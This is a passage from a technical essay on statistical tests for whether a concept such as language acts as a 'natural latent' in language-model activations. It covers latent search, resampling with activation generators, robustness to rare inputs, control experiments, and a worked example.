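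If the search starts with a constant Λ and allows it more entropy, the mediation error of the best latent falls, and at some point its redundancy errors start to rise. A good natural latent exists if the mediation error is close to zero before that point. Often it isn't, because explaining a dependence can take more information than the observables share. *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* (June 2026) gives the example of a random bit and a copy that is wrong 10% of the time. They share 0.531 bits, but the simplest exact mediator carries 0.873 bits.

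This search looks practical for latents with a modest number of values. One network could assign a label to each input, and a separate probe for each observable could predict that label. H(Λ) minus a probe's cross-entropy is a lower bound on I(X_i; Λ), so the search would not reward information that the probes can't find. *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network* (De Andrade, Harell and Bajić, 2026) describes one related method, a three-channel compression system that separates what several vision tasks have in common from what each needs on its own.

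None of this determines which variables should count as observables. If the search were run on the four bits with an even number of 1s, it would return a different perfect latent for each way of pairing the bits.

### Resampling one observable from the rest

Another method constructs a latent directly by replacing each observable with a new sample drawn from its distribution given all the others. The new samples together are the latent. Suppose the observables are the network's states on three passages that share only their language. If two of the passages are French, the state for the third is replaced with the state for some other French passage, which has its own topic and wording, so the new samples preserve only the language of the originals.

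The main attraction of the resampled latent is that a bad score limits how good any other latent can be. With three or more observables, if any latent satisfies both conditions well, the resampled one can't be much worse. In the example of 24 noisy measurements of one quantity, the resampled latent had a strong redundancy error of 2.13 bits, about the same as the known latent's. This rules out any latent with both errors below about 0.13 bits. The conclusion is modest, but an ordinary search that fails to find a good latent doesn't rule any out.

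The resampled latent contains randomness, so getting a deterministic one requires the theorem that converts stochastic latents to deterministic ones. In the comments on *Redux: Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, a contributor reports a computer-checked extension of this theorem to any number of observables, with a bound that depends on their number.

Resampling requires a model of how activations vary together, and until recently nobody had a good one for language models. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, the type used in many image generators, on a billion activation vectors from the residual streams of two Llama models. They describe the generated activations as nearly indistinguishable from real ones. The longest training run took 5.6 days on one graphics processor.

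Their scores, measured by Fréchet distance (lower is better), are slightly less favorable. For the smaller Llama, the best generator scored 0.53, compared with 1.99 for activations rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder and 0.22 for a second set of real activations. For the larger Llama, the figures were 5.93, 6.91 and 2.60, so the generator's score was closer to the autoencoder's than to that of real activations. Fréchet distance compares only averages and covariances, whereas resampling requires a generator that reproduces every kind of dependence correctly.

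The bigger obstacle is that the generator produces whole vectors rather than one part given another. An experimenter could approximately resample half of a vector with a method from image editing, holding the known half fixed at each step while the model fills in the rest. The generator was also trained mainly on one layer, and it treats each token separately, so it can't resample one token position from another. It might soon make resampling practical for groups of axes within a layer, but not yet for separate passages.

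### What rare inputs can do

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows with a counterexample that nearly identical predictions are not enough. A channel takes in a million random bits, X_1, and outputs another million, X_2. Alice is almost sure that the channel copies its input perfectly, while Bob is almost sure that it is broken and that its output is unrelated to its input. Each assigns the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰.

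Alice's natural latent is the whole message, and Bob's is a constant. Both have errors of about a billionth of a bit. The KL divergence between the two models is about 50 bits in either direction, which is tiny for a system of this size, but the latents differ by a million bits.

Commenters doubted that this matters much in practice. One argued that an agent with two incompatible theories would keep a separate set of concepts for each, and that the datasets of real networks don't differ in this way. The exact numbers are artificial, but a milder version could easily occur in a test on text. Suppose one pair of passages in 1,000 is an accidental duplicate, the other pairs are unrelated, and each passage contains 1,000 bits. The duplicates alone give the pairs about 0.99 bits of mutual information, so a constant, which would be a perfect mediator without them, misses by almost one bit. An experimenter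 who checks 500 pairs has a 61% chance of seeing no duplicates.

Resampling helps somewhat. In the counterexample, the two agents' resampled latents still differ by about a million bits, but what they imply about the channel differs by only about 100 bits on average. A later addition to the essay proves a general bound, which the essay calls mediocre because it grows with the number of observables.

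The experimenter can also change how common the rare cases are. According to *A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, a latent that stays approximately natural as the proportions of a mixture change is also approximately natural over each part. For language, this suggests repeating the test with more passages that quote a second language or contain computer code, and reporting the errors for those passages separately.

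### Controls

Each control below detects a different mistake. I added the last one to the usual list because a mediation test is easy to pass by accident.

| Control | Expected result | Mistake it catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained network | The same probe does clearly worse | Crediting training with what was already in the text |
| Random rotation of the layer | Large groups give similar errors | Treating a fact about the axes as a fact about the layer |
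| Random groupings of equal size | The chosen grouping is typical | Picking a grouping to suit the concept |
| Shuffled latent | The probe learns nothing, and mediation is no better than with a constant | Leaks between training and test data, or too little data per label |
| Meaningless latent | Redundancy fails | Too little noise, or too powerful a probe |
| Planted dependence | The estimator finds it | An estimator too weak to refute mediation |

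The untrained network matters as much for probes as for sparse autoencoders. Using 99 random groupings is convenient because an ordinary grouping then has a 1% chance of beating them all.

Shuffling the labels is a useful check when testing for mediation. Sorting passages into four languages leaves a quarter of the data for each estimate, which could lower the measured dependence even if language explained none of it. Shuffled labels split the data the same way but explain none of the dependence, so any drop they cause is an artefact of the smaller samples.

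A good meaningless latent is whether the passage contains an odd number of e's. The network's exact state usually determines this, so if the latent passes, the test is counting details just because the network retains them. For the planted dependence, the experimenter could shift both observables by the same amount, chosen at random from eight values. If the shifts are large compared with the noise, the estimate should rise by about 3 bits.

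### One concept from start to finish

Consider a test of language on a small language model. The experimenter collects newspaper articles in four equally common languages, removes duplicates, and keeps some newspapers aside for the final measurements. Before looking at any activations, they write down one layer, three noise levels, a family of probes and three partitions:

- two random halves of the layer's neurons at the end of one article, with 100 different divisions
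- the layer's whole state at the end of two articles from the same newspaper, run separately
- the layer's whole state for one article in two networks trained from different seeds

None of the partitions refers to language. Pairing articles by language would have put the concept into the observables. The experimenter also sets the thresholds, say 0.05 bits for redundancy and 0.1 bits for mediation. If Alice's and Bob's latents both met these thresholds, knowing either latent would leave at most 0.1 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.2 of the 2 bits of uncertainty about the other.

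They then train the probes, run the line-ups with candidates from the same language, and repeat everything with the controls. As an example of possible results, suppose that the articles also cover eight equally common topics, that every observable reveals its article's language and topic, and that the noise hides everything else. Each newspaper prints in one language and covers all the topics equally. The table gives the mediation error and then the largest redundancy error, both in bits. For pairs of articles, the latent describes the first article in each pair.

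| Latent | Two halves of a layer | Two articles | Two seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A constant | 5, 0 | 2, 0 | 5, 0 |
| Language | 3, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Language and topic | 0, 0 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Odd number of e's | 5, 1 | 2, 1 | 5, 1 |

Language is redundant everywhere. If the untrained network did much worse, the experimenter could conclude that training made language easy to read from many parts of the network, and that the result doesn't depend on one way of dividing the network.

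They could not conclude that language is the natural latent of the layer. Language leaves 3 bits of dependence unexplained between the two halves and between the two seeds, and the latent that passes in those cases is language and topic together. Language passes on its own only for pairs of articles, so the translation guarantee covers only people who model such pairs. Even there, language would fail if the newspapers specialised in particular topics. With real newspapers, house style would probably also create some dependence that language does not explain.

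If language passed equally well in the untrained network, the result would reflect the newspaper text rather than what the network learned. If it passed on one division of the neurons but failed on most of the other 99, the experimenter should suspect that the pass depended on that division. If it failed only on articles containing quotations, the latent would be natural over a narrower set of articles than the average suggested.

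If the probes failed on every partition, they might be too weak, so the experimenter should check whether they can recover another property the state is known to contain, such as the last word. If the line-up found no leftover dependence but also missed the planted 3 bits, the mediation result would be uninformative, and the experimenter could report only the redundancy errors.
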